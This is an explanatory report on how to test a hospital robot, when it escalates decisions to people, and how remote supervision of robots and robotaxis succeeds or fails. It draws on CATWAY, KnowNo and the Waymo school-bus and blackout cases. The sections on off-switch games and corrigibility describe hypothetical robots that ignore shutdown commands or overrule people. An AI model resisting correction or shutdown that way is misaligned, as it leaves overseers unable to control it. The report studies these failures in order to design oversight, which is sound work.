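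The hospital can combine the two by measuring frequent events in the corridor and simulating the rest. Suppose staff watch 20,000 passes over about ten weeks and see ten patients stumble near the robot, and the simulation finds that one stumble in 100 ends in an injury. The estimate is then one injury in 200,000 passes. Because ten stumbles is a small count, the true stumbling rate could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly twice the observed rate, which puts the injury rate between about 1 in 420,000 and 1 in 110,000. The hospital gets this useful estimate in ten weeks instead of three years, but it covers only injuries that begin with a stumble and is only as reliable as the simulated figure of one in 100.

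A formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that engineers never simulated. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) represents each advisory as a range of permitted climb rates, with a delay before the pilot responds and a minimum acceleration afterwards. For advice to maintain a climb, the delay is five seconds. A proof based on those numbers holds for any flight path within them, but not if the pilot takes six seconds to respond. In the hospital, engineers could prove that the robot never selects an action whose predicted harm is above the limit, but not that the prediction is right.

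The methods are most useful when the results of one correct the others. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team did this for a robot that hands table legs to a person. The robot should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are all correct. The team used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to revise the models and requirements for the others. In another case it describes, a robot arm for catching space debris appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but trials on a physical test rig then revealed the hardware's limits.

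The hospital can do the same on a small scale by staging a few hundred passes with staff acting as patients, measuring how close the robot comes, and comparing the distances with the simulated ones. If the real robot regularly passes 10 centimetres closer than the simulation predicted, engineers should correct the model and run the million simulated passes again before the robot operates near patients.

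## Deciding when the robot must ask a person

Even a well-tested robot will meet situations in which it should not decide alone. Its designers therefore need a rule for escalation, or handing a decision to a person. The robot should ask often enough to keep its mistakes from affecting patients, but not so often that sending a porter would take no more staff time.

### Why a narrow lead is a poor trigger

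The simplest rule is for the robot to ask a person whenever the best action's total is only slightly higher than the second best's. The hospital robot's total is 0.81 for passing the patient slowly and 0.79 for passing at full speed, so it would ask if the rule required a lead of at least 0.05. It would also ask about harmless ties, such as which side of a parked bed to pass on.

More seriously, a wrong input can widen the lead. Suppose the software mistakes the patient for a laundry trolley and gives all three actions a perfect safety mark. Full speed then scores 1.00 and passing slowly scores 0.88. The lead grows from 0.02 to 0.12, so the robot passes at full speed without asking. The Cruise taxi's software likewise passed on the wrong location of the impact as a fact, so later steps had no sign of uncertainty to act on.

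*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) found the same misplaced confidence in language models that turn a person's instructions into robot actions. One model classified each household instruction ten times, choosing from clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. It answered "clear" all ten times for 199 instructions, but 38 of those were not clear. Some of those 38 may be debatable, since only one person checked the correct labels. But a rule based on the size of the lead could not have caught any of them, because ten votes to none is the largest lead possible.

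### Other reasons to ask

Uncertainty about the inputs is a better reason for the robot to ask a person than a narrow lead for the top-scoring option. The software in Uber's car changed its label for the woman in Tempe several times in the last few seconds before the crash, and a rule based on unstable labels would have been triggered before the car detected an emergency. Such a rule would still miss mistakes where the software detects no uncertainty, as with the trolley.

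An unfamiliar situation is a reason to ask a person even when the software reports high confidence, because the tests provide little evidence of how reliable that confidence is. For example, a robot tuned on an orthopaedic ward could compare what it senses with its test records and ask when it first encounters a running child. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proposes a way to detect a missing criterion in a robot that infers what a person values from their orders. Such a robot should nearly always obey the first order. If it calculates that it should disobey, its calculations are probably leaving something out, and it should be more obedient from then on. Robots obeyed less than they should have when they lacked a relevant criterion, and more when they had irrelevant extra ones.

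Severe or irreversible outcomes can justify asking a person even when they are unlikely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important consideration. A robot can retrieve a sample it delivered to the wrong ward, but it can't reverse a broken hip. If this were the only trigger, though, the robot would ask constantly, because whenever it passes someone, that person could conceivably fall.

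Disagreement between evaluators is another warning. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several evaluators score each action. The more these scores differ from their scores for a designated safe action, the more the system favours the safe action. Agreement is weaker evidence if the evaluators learned from the same data. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of trailing drip lines. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1 per cent of lines. If both miss the same 6 per cent, joint failures are six times as common as expected. Ghanem recommends measuring a ratio of this kind instead of assuming that products from different suppliers fail independently.

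### Deriving the threshold from costs

A robot that asks about every doubt will ask about trivial ones, and a robot that asks about every possible injury will never finish a delivery. A loss matrix combines the two considerations. It is a table that states how bad each possible response is in each possible situation. CATWAY, the program Derner built, uses this one to decide what a robot should do with an instruction:

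| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An instruction counts as unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because the person may insist. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for asking, plus a 1 in 20 chance of a penalty of 20 if the robot then carries out the instruction.

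Suppose an instruction can only be clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected losses are

execute: 20(1 − p)

ask: p + 2(1 − p)

Executing has the lower expected loss when 18(1 − p) is less than p, so the robot should execute only if p exceeds 18/19, or about 94.7 per cent. By the same method, refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 2/5. The robot should ask when p is between those two values.

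If executing an unsafe instruction costs u instead of 20, the upper threshold becomes

p > (u − 2)/(u − 1)

With a penalty of 5, the robot executes once it is more than 75 per cent sure that the instruction is clear. With a penalty of 100, it has to be more than 98/99, or about 99 per cent, sure. The threshold for refusing stays at 2/5, so a higher penalty only makes the robot ask in some cases where it would have executed. Higher penalties for asking have the opposite effect. Doubling both of them lowers the original threshold for executing from 18/19 to 8/9.

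With all four conditions possible, the robot prefers executing to asking when

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe)

Two instructions can therefore both be 90 per cent likely to be clear and still need different responses. If the other probabilities are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, in that order, the right-hand side is 0.54 and the robot executes the instruction. If they are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.96 and the robot asks a person.

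Like the weights, the losses are value judgements, which raises the question of who should choose them. The probabilities are claims about the world, and the rule works only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the instructions rated 95 per cent likely to be clear are in fact clear. A high threshold is hard to check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 99 executed instructions are unsafe, a hospital would need to see about 300 in a row with none unsafe.

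### How CATWAY performed

CATWAY has a language model classify each instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A statistical formula turns these eleven answers into four probabilities, and the loss matrix then determines the response. Derner fitted the formula to 432 labelled household instructions and then kept it fixed. The tests used three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. They covered 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, an outside collection of smart-home navigation tasks.

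The two robot and household sets contained 142 unsafe instructions. Across the six model set-ups, CATWAY made 852 decisions on these instructions: it refused 849 times, asked a person three times and executed none. Several simpler methods also executed none. A prompt that just told the model the losses led to four being executed, but that difference could be chance. For any one set-up, zero out of 142 is compatible with a true execution rate of up to 2.1 per cent, which would be far too high for a hospital.

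The average loss separates the methods better. In the table, lower is better, and the figures are means over the six set-ups.

| Method | Household | Factory and delivery robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Set rule in the style of KnowNo | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Fixed weights and thresholds | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
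| Model plans without a gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY was significantly better than the last three methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 for the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse. The comparison somewhat favours CATWAY because those three methods had no labelled examples to learn from.

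It achieved the lower loss partly by being cautious. It carried out 72 per cent of the clear household instructions straight away, compared with 92 per cent for the plain prompt. Nearly 60 per cent of the household test instructions had something wrong with them. In a hospital where almost every instruction is fine, most of its questions would be unnecessary.

The model with the 38 mistaken unanimous votes shows what can go wrong when confidence measured in one place guides decisions in another. Derner also tested a gate that used only the ten votes. This gate must reserve some probability for answers the model never gave, and a constant ν, fitted to the household data, sets how much. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each other condition gets ν/(10 + 4ν). Under the rule for four conditions, the gate executes only if 10 + ν is greater than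 25ν, so ν must be below 5/12, or about 0.417. The fitted value for this model was 0.447, so the gate would not execute even after ten votes for "clear".

The gate therefore made the robot ask even when all ten votes were for "clear", so the robot never carried out a clear instruction straight away. This did little harm on household instructions, because many of the unanimous votes were wrong. For the factory and delivery robots, all 42 unanimous votes for "clear" were right, so the 42 questions were unnecessary. Adding the three ratings cut the average loss for these robots from 0.27 to 0.03.

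These tests covered only decisions about text. No robot moved, even in simulation, and a script supplied the replies to the robot's questions. Derner wrote the new robot tasks with the help of an AI model from the same family as one of the models tested. The results support using an explicit loss matrix to decide which instructions to question, but they do not show whether a robot could recognise a patient who is about to faint.

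### Fixed weights and prediction sets

The fixed-weight method in the table comes from TRUST-NAV. To decide whether to act on an instruction, it adds up three weighted risk ratings and compares the total with set thresholds. If the hospital decides that an accident is five times as bad as it had assumed, somebody has to retune the formula. With a loss matrix, they would only need to change one entry, and the thresholds would adjust to match. On TRUST-NAV, the fixed weights beat CATWAY for two of the six set-ups, but for another their loss was 0.34 against CATWAY's 0.13, so their success depended heavily on the model.

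KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), starts from an acceptable failure rate instead of costs. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option.

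Before deployment, the engineers collect about 400 scenarios with known right answers and record the model's confidence in the right answer for each. For a target of 85 per cent, they find the level that about 85 per cent of those figures reach. If that level is 0.2, the robot keeps every option with at least that much confidence. When the plastic bowl has 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks a person. When the figures are 0.75 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

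The set contains the right answer at least 85 per cent of the time even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a worse model produces larger sets, which make the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to a model biased towards certain answer letters, the robot still met the target but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent.

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so a robot can still fail to carry it out. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot had the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Answering the robot's questions also took a lot of human effort. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75 per cent, the robot completed 74 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent without help, but it asked at least one question in 92 per cent of them.

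The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the 400 scenarios and that the person always answers correctly. Its main drawback for safety is that it counts all failures equally. Throwing away the wrong snack counts as much towards the permitted 15 per cent as putting metal in a microwave. A hospital could lower the permitted rate to prevent the dangerous failures, but the robot would then also ask more questions about snacks.

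In Derner's tests outside the household setting, there was no significant difference in performance between a version of this method and CATWAY. Deriving the threshold from costs makes it easier to explain and adjust, but did not measurably improve decisions in unfamiliar settings.

### Why an uncertain robot gains by asking

In an ordinary weighted score, the hospital robot's option to "ask a nurse" loses marks for punctuality and offers nothing that "stop and wait" does not. Asking can score higher only if the calculation allows for the possibility that the robot's marks or weights are wrong.

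Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked this out for a robot that wants to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Let U be the action's true value to the person, with switching off worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, the expected value of waiting is

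E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose a shortcut through a ward has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, perhaps because patients there are asleep. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Asking a person first is worth 8, because the person allows the good cases and stops the bad ones. The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and disappears when it has no doubt.

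The result assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the person is always right. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, so asking is better only if e is below one third. If the robot is 98 per cent sure that the shortcut is good, e has to be below about 4 per cent. The surer the robot is, the more reliable a person must be to improve on its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a less crude model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

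An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* adds that a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. That objection matters for tasks where the robot would otherwise prevent people's mistakes, but few hospitals would want a delivery robot to overrule a nurse who tells it to stop.

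*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfect decision-makers, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about what they want. It therefore advises against building robots on learning methods that give a single answer with no measure of uncertainty. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that uncertainty may still not be enough, because a system might not value learning, or might doubt that asking would reveal what people really want.

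### When the robot and the person know different things

A person may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows only which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows only which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case.

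| User's system | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running old code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asking only about new code, which might crash the computer. An assistant that serves the user perfectly will therefore sometimes act without asking, even though the user is rational.

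Giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication between the user and the assistant, does not always make the assistant ask more often. But Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the user. A remote nurse who gets only the question "Proceed?" is in a much worse position than that user, so the hospital robot should also send its camera view, its planned path and the reason it is uncertain.

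### When the robot itself is wrong

The off-switch argument depends on the robot having a sound idea of what it is uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can undermine the argument. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign in place of a minus, so it calculates that the bad case is worth 54.

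That robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both of the values it considers possible are greater than 1. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. This happens in 5 per cent of all cases, which together contribute −2.5 to the overall average. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2, the overall average would be −0.6, so no strategy by the person could make it positive.

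A stop command that does not depend on the robot's calculations fixes this. The person can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. Carey does not regard this as a complete solution, because it fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. It still makes sense for the hospital, because a robot whose safety weight has changed from 0.7 to −0.7 has no reason to ask a person before hitting a patient. Neither the robot's questions nor its stop button should therefore depend on the score.

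A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five standard criteria for corrigibility and proves that no single reward, added up over time, can secure all five across every situation in which the system could shut down or tamper with its own reward. The paper instead proposes a priority ranking that puts separate safety goals above the task.

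### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a human supervisor who also has to decide when to pay attention. At each step, an AI system chooses whether to act or ask, while the supervisor chooses whether to trust it or check. The supervisor can correct an action only if the system asks and the supervisor checks at the same step. Both lose points for an unsafe action, for each question and for each check.

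The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the person cannot become worse off when acting alone becomes more attractive to the system. The main conditions are that the system and the person have closely linked interests and that the person gains nothing from the questions themselves. When both receive the same points, as in the paper's experiments, the result is true by definition, so the theorem reveals little about systems whose goals differ from ours. The paper also proves weaker versions for goals that differ by a limited amount.

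In one experiment, a simulated agent learned a route across a grid, and then the researchers put lava on it. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for a question and a check. Ignoring effects on later steps, a question that prevents the accident is worth asking whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent. The supervisor could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. After 2,500 rounds of training, the agent no longer stepped into the lava, and it ended up asking at 28 per cent of steps, down from about half.

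In the other experiment, two language models learned to handle office and household software tasks, such as deciding which guests should get access to a smart lock. The acting model asked at 99 per cent of risky points and 4 per cent of safe ones. But a language model also played the person, checking 99.8 per cent of the risky points, and few people could check that consistently for a whole shift. The systems in both experiments also learned from accidents, with unsafe outcomes in about 15 per cent of the early runs on the grid. A hospital would have to do this training in simulation, so how well the rule worked would depend on how realistic the simulated patients were.

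### The time test

Asking a person protects no one if the answer comes too late. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, people cannot realistically approve each action, and the remaining options are to use a response they have authorised in advance or not to automate the decision.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1 metre per second and detects the patient 2 metres ahead. It would reach the patient in two seconds, but a nurse might need ten to notice the alert, look at the camera picture and reply, or longer if another robot is already waiting for an answer. Uber's one-second pause before braking, meant partly to let the operator take over, was also too short for a person to respond.

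A safe prearranged response can also give the robot time to ask a person. If the hospital robot stops as soon as it is in doubt, the nurse has as long as the blood can wait, perhaps ten minutes, to answer. If the Cruise taxi had stayed still after its first stop, it would have had time to ask its remote staff where the woman was.

Ghanem says an accountable person should set the limits of such responses beforehand, the responses should be reversible, and people should review a sample of them afterwards. An action outside the limits has to wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine should not be able to take it. He wrote these rules for software security, where a program can often undo its changes. He says physical systems need separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible.

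For the hospital robot, slowing down and stopping usually meet the condition, but passing close to someone does not. Stopping also fails to meet it if a resuscitation team is running up behind the robot. The hospital could authorise the robot to pull into a marked bay instead, provided it can reach one in time without endangering anyone else. If a corridor has no such bay, and a stopped robot could delay an emergency team for longer than a person would take to move it, the hospital should use porters on that route instead of the robot.

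## Organising supervision that can catch a wrong score

A hospital that lets its robot stop and ask needs someone to answer, and that person may be busy, out of contact or wrong. How useful they are depends on what they are allowed to do, what they can see, and how many robots ask at the same time.

### What each power requires

| Power | Time the person has | What they need to see | Skill they need |
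|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A quarter of a second per choice, so in practice only whole plans | The scene and the planned action | Judging the task itself |
| Answer a question | As long as the robot can safely wait | The thing the question is about | Recognising it and knowing the local rules |
| Choose among proposals | The same, with more to compare | Every proposal and its risks | Noticing when all of them are bad |
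| Stop the robot | A second or two | A continuous view of the robot | Spotting danger early, and knowing when a stop is dangerous |
| Take over | Several seconds to get ready, then constant attention | Live pictures with little delay | Driving this particular robot, with regular practice |

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles what their remote assistants do. Nearly all the powers the companies described involve answering questions or choosing among proposals. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can only give information or advice. May Mobility's assistants can approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's normal behaviour, and Motional's can suggest a different path. Waymo has a tool for moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla's assistants can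 drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

Markey's office criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, against 150 in the United States. Delay is a serious problem for remote driving, because a car at 35 mph covers 4.7 metres in 300 milliseconds. But an extra tenth of a second matters very little when an assistant needs several seconds to answer a query from a stationary car.

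It also matters whether an intervention makes the robot more or less cautious. Suppose a robot gets 9,900 of 10,000 decisions right, and a supervisor corrects 70 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the good decisions. The supervisor removes 70 errors and adds 198. If the wrong interventions only make the robot pause in an empty corridor, the hospital may gladly accept them. If they send the robot forward when it was right to stop, the supervisor may do more harm than good. A single person should therefore be able to stop the robot easily, but overruling a safety stop should require stronger evidence.

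### How often people catch the mistake

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot first led half of them into the wrong room. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

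The exit was real, so following the robot was not a mistake in itself, and some participants may have assumed that nobody would endanger them during an experiment. A small follow-up is more worrying because most participants still did not leave by the door they knew when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a Volvo test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who hit the object saw it but apparently expected the car to deal with it.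 Monitoring whether hospital supervisors are looking at the screen would not detect this failure.

Expertise gives only partial protection. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and let them consult ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, who scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and nobody had asked the doctors to act as supervisors, but a nurse answering a robot's question is likely to have had much less training in spotting AI errors.

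People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A good hospital robot should make dangerous choices even less often, so improving the robot may make its supervisor more likely to miss the ones that remain. Airports address this by inserting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images their screeners check. The hospital could insert recorded encounters with known errors into its assistants' queue, without sending the assistants' answers to any robot.

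Changing when people see the AI's advice can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this on 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. These people accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away. They still accepted some wrong advice, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. In the corridor, the software could ask a nurse what is in front of the robot before showing how the robot has classified it. Each answer would take longer, so the hospital would need more people.

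### What to put on the supervisor's screen

An obvious way to help a supervisor catch a wrong score is to show how the robot calculated it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, tested a very similar approach in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a weighted sum. Some saw its criteria and weights, while others saw only its prediction.

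People who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely. They were also worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much to look at. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together.

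The laundry-trolley example suggests why weights help so little. When the software mistakes the patient for a trolley, the weights and the sum are still correct, and the wider lead makes the totals look more convincing. A nurse could catch the error at once from the words "laundry trolley" beside a picture of a man with a walking frame. The screen should therefore show the checkable information behind the marks, such as what the robot has detected, where it expects people to move and how close it plans to pass.

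Remote supervision works only if the picture is good enough. An assistant who sees through the robot's camera has the same glare and blind spots as the robot, whereas a nurse standing in the corridor has an independent view.

The weights belong on a different screen, for someone who reviews many decisions together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from real-time oversight of single decisions and from enforcement by compliance staff. Suppose a changed range on the safety scale raises the share of passes made at full speed from 10 to 40 per cent. At 300 passes a day, the number of fast passes rises from 30 to 120, and an engineer looking at the log would notice the next morning. A nurse who sees five passes a day would see two fast ones instead of an occasional one, and would probably not suspect a problem.

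### The Austin school buses

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three human drivers then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind did the same, but nobody crashed.

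The car had been doing the right thing until the assistant replied. A short calculation shows why one reply should not have been enough. Suppose the software was 95 per cent sure that the bus was loading, and that assistants give the wrong answer to such questions 2 per cent of the time. The chance that the bus is loading after a "No" is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

If an assistant who is right 98 per cent of the time said "No", there would therefore still be a 28 per cent chance that children were getting on. If a second assistant also said "No" and their errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.8 per cent. Two people looking at the same blurred picture would not make independent errors, so a second camera angle could help as much as a second opinion. These probabilities are invented, since Waymo has not published how sure its software was.

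All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist about to enter the path an assistant suggests. If the car requests help because it cannot tell whether a bus is loading, it has much less evidence with which to reject a wrong answer.

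Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received outdated pictures. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing, which the senator criticises, cannot explain this error. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No". One guess is that the signals looked off because four drivers had just gone past the bus.

This is the only Austin case for which the NTSB has published both the question to the assistant and the answer. The NTSB also mentions a case on 14 January, involving a bus on a route for pupils with special needs, but describes no exchange with an assistant. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that investigators later added an incident from 25 March. Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in the city for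 illegally passing school buses by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. Nobody has shown that assistants were involved in most of them.

Waymo blamed its software for the wider problem and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo told CBS News in January that there had been no collisions and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.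 It also praised the school district for reportedly reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. These figures do not show which group does better without the current number of violations by human drivers and the number of school buses each group met.

In another case, a remote assistant was useful. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency number and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the kerb. The assistant had time to think because the car had already stopped.

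### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off the electricity to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer.

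*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Some accounts confuse the stops with the cars and report more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis. About 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, up to 64, somebody had to fetch the car.

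| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car so that other units can get in |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.32 p.m. | The city warns robotaxi companies to avoid the area of another fire |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking the street near that fire |
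| 5.53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the same car |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. Calls from the city rose at the same time as questions from the cars, and for the same reason.

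Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports him. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, but they sent requests about them one at a time, when the sensible answer depended largely on whether the power was out across the district. A manager could have authorised the four-way-stop rule once for every car in the area, reserved requests for the difficult junctions, and called some of the cars in. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively. This will shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a check from each crossing, so the company needs good evidence that the check was rarely necessary.

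Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the assistants recommended, or the company might have managed its queue badly. Waymo's description of a backlog fits the last explanation best. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If assistants answer the oldest request first, they may give a car permission to go when another is parked in front of it.

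### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 robots each ask a question once every 10 hours and each answer takes a person 2 minutes. Together the robots ask 100 questions an hour, which take 200 minutes to answer, so on average 3.3 people are busy answering at any time. If each robot asks every 10 minutes instead, there are 6,000 questions an hour, and on average 200 people are busy.

Employing just over the average number is not enough, because questions arrive in bunches. The standard queueing formula for random arrivals and varying answer times gives these results for the quiet case:

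| Assistants on duty | Questions that have to wait | Average wait over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 15% | 7 seconds |
| 7 | 6% | 2 seconds |

Six assistants seem to be enough until something makes all the robots ask for help more often. Together they can answer 180 questions an hour. If every robot needs help again after 10 minutes of driving, the queue grows until only about 30 of the 1,000 robots are moving at any moment, while 6 are getting an answer and 964 are standing still, each for more than five hours. Doubling the staff to 12 would get only another 30 moving. Answering one question for the whole fleet, or making each robot ask half as often, would cost far less than hiring.

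Outsiders cannot do this calculation properly for any real fleet, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo says it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 cars, which works out to roughly 43 cars per assistant. It treats the official ratio as confidential and declined to give it at a hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA.

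The ratio would not be very informative without the number of questions and the time each one takes. If answers take 20 seconds, 70 people are fully occupied once 3,000 cars each need an answer every 14 minutes. If all 70 had worked only for the 829 cars in the blackout, they would have been fully occupied once each car needed an answer every four minutes. A car crossing a district full of dark signals could easily need help that often if it asked at every junction. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies, which helps a great deal on a normal day.

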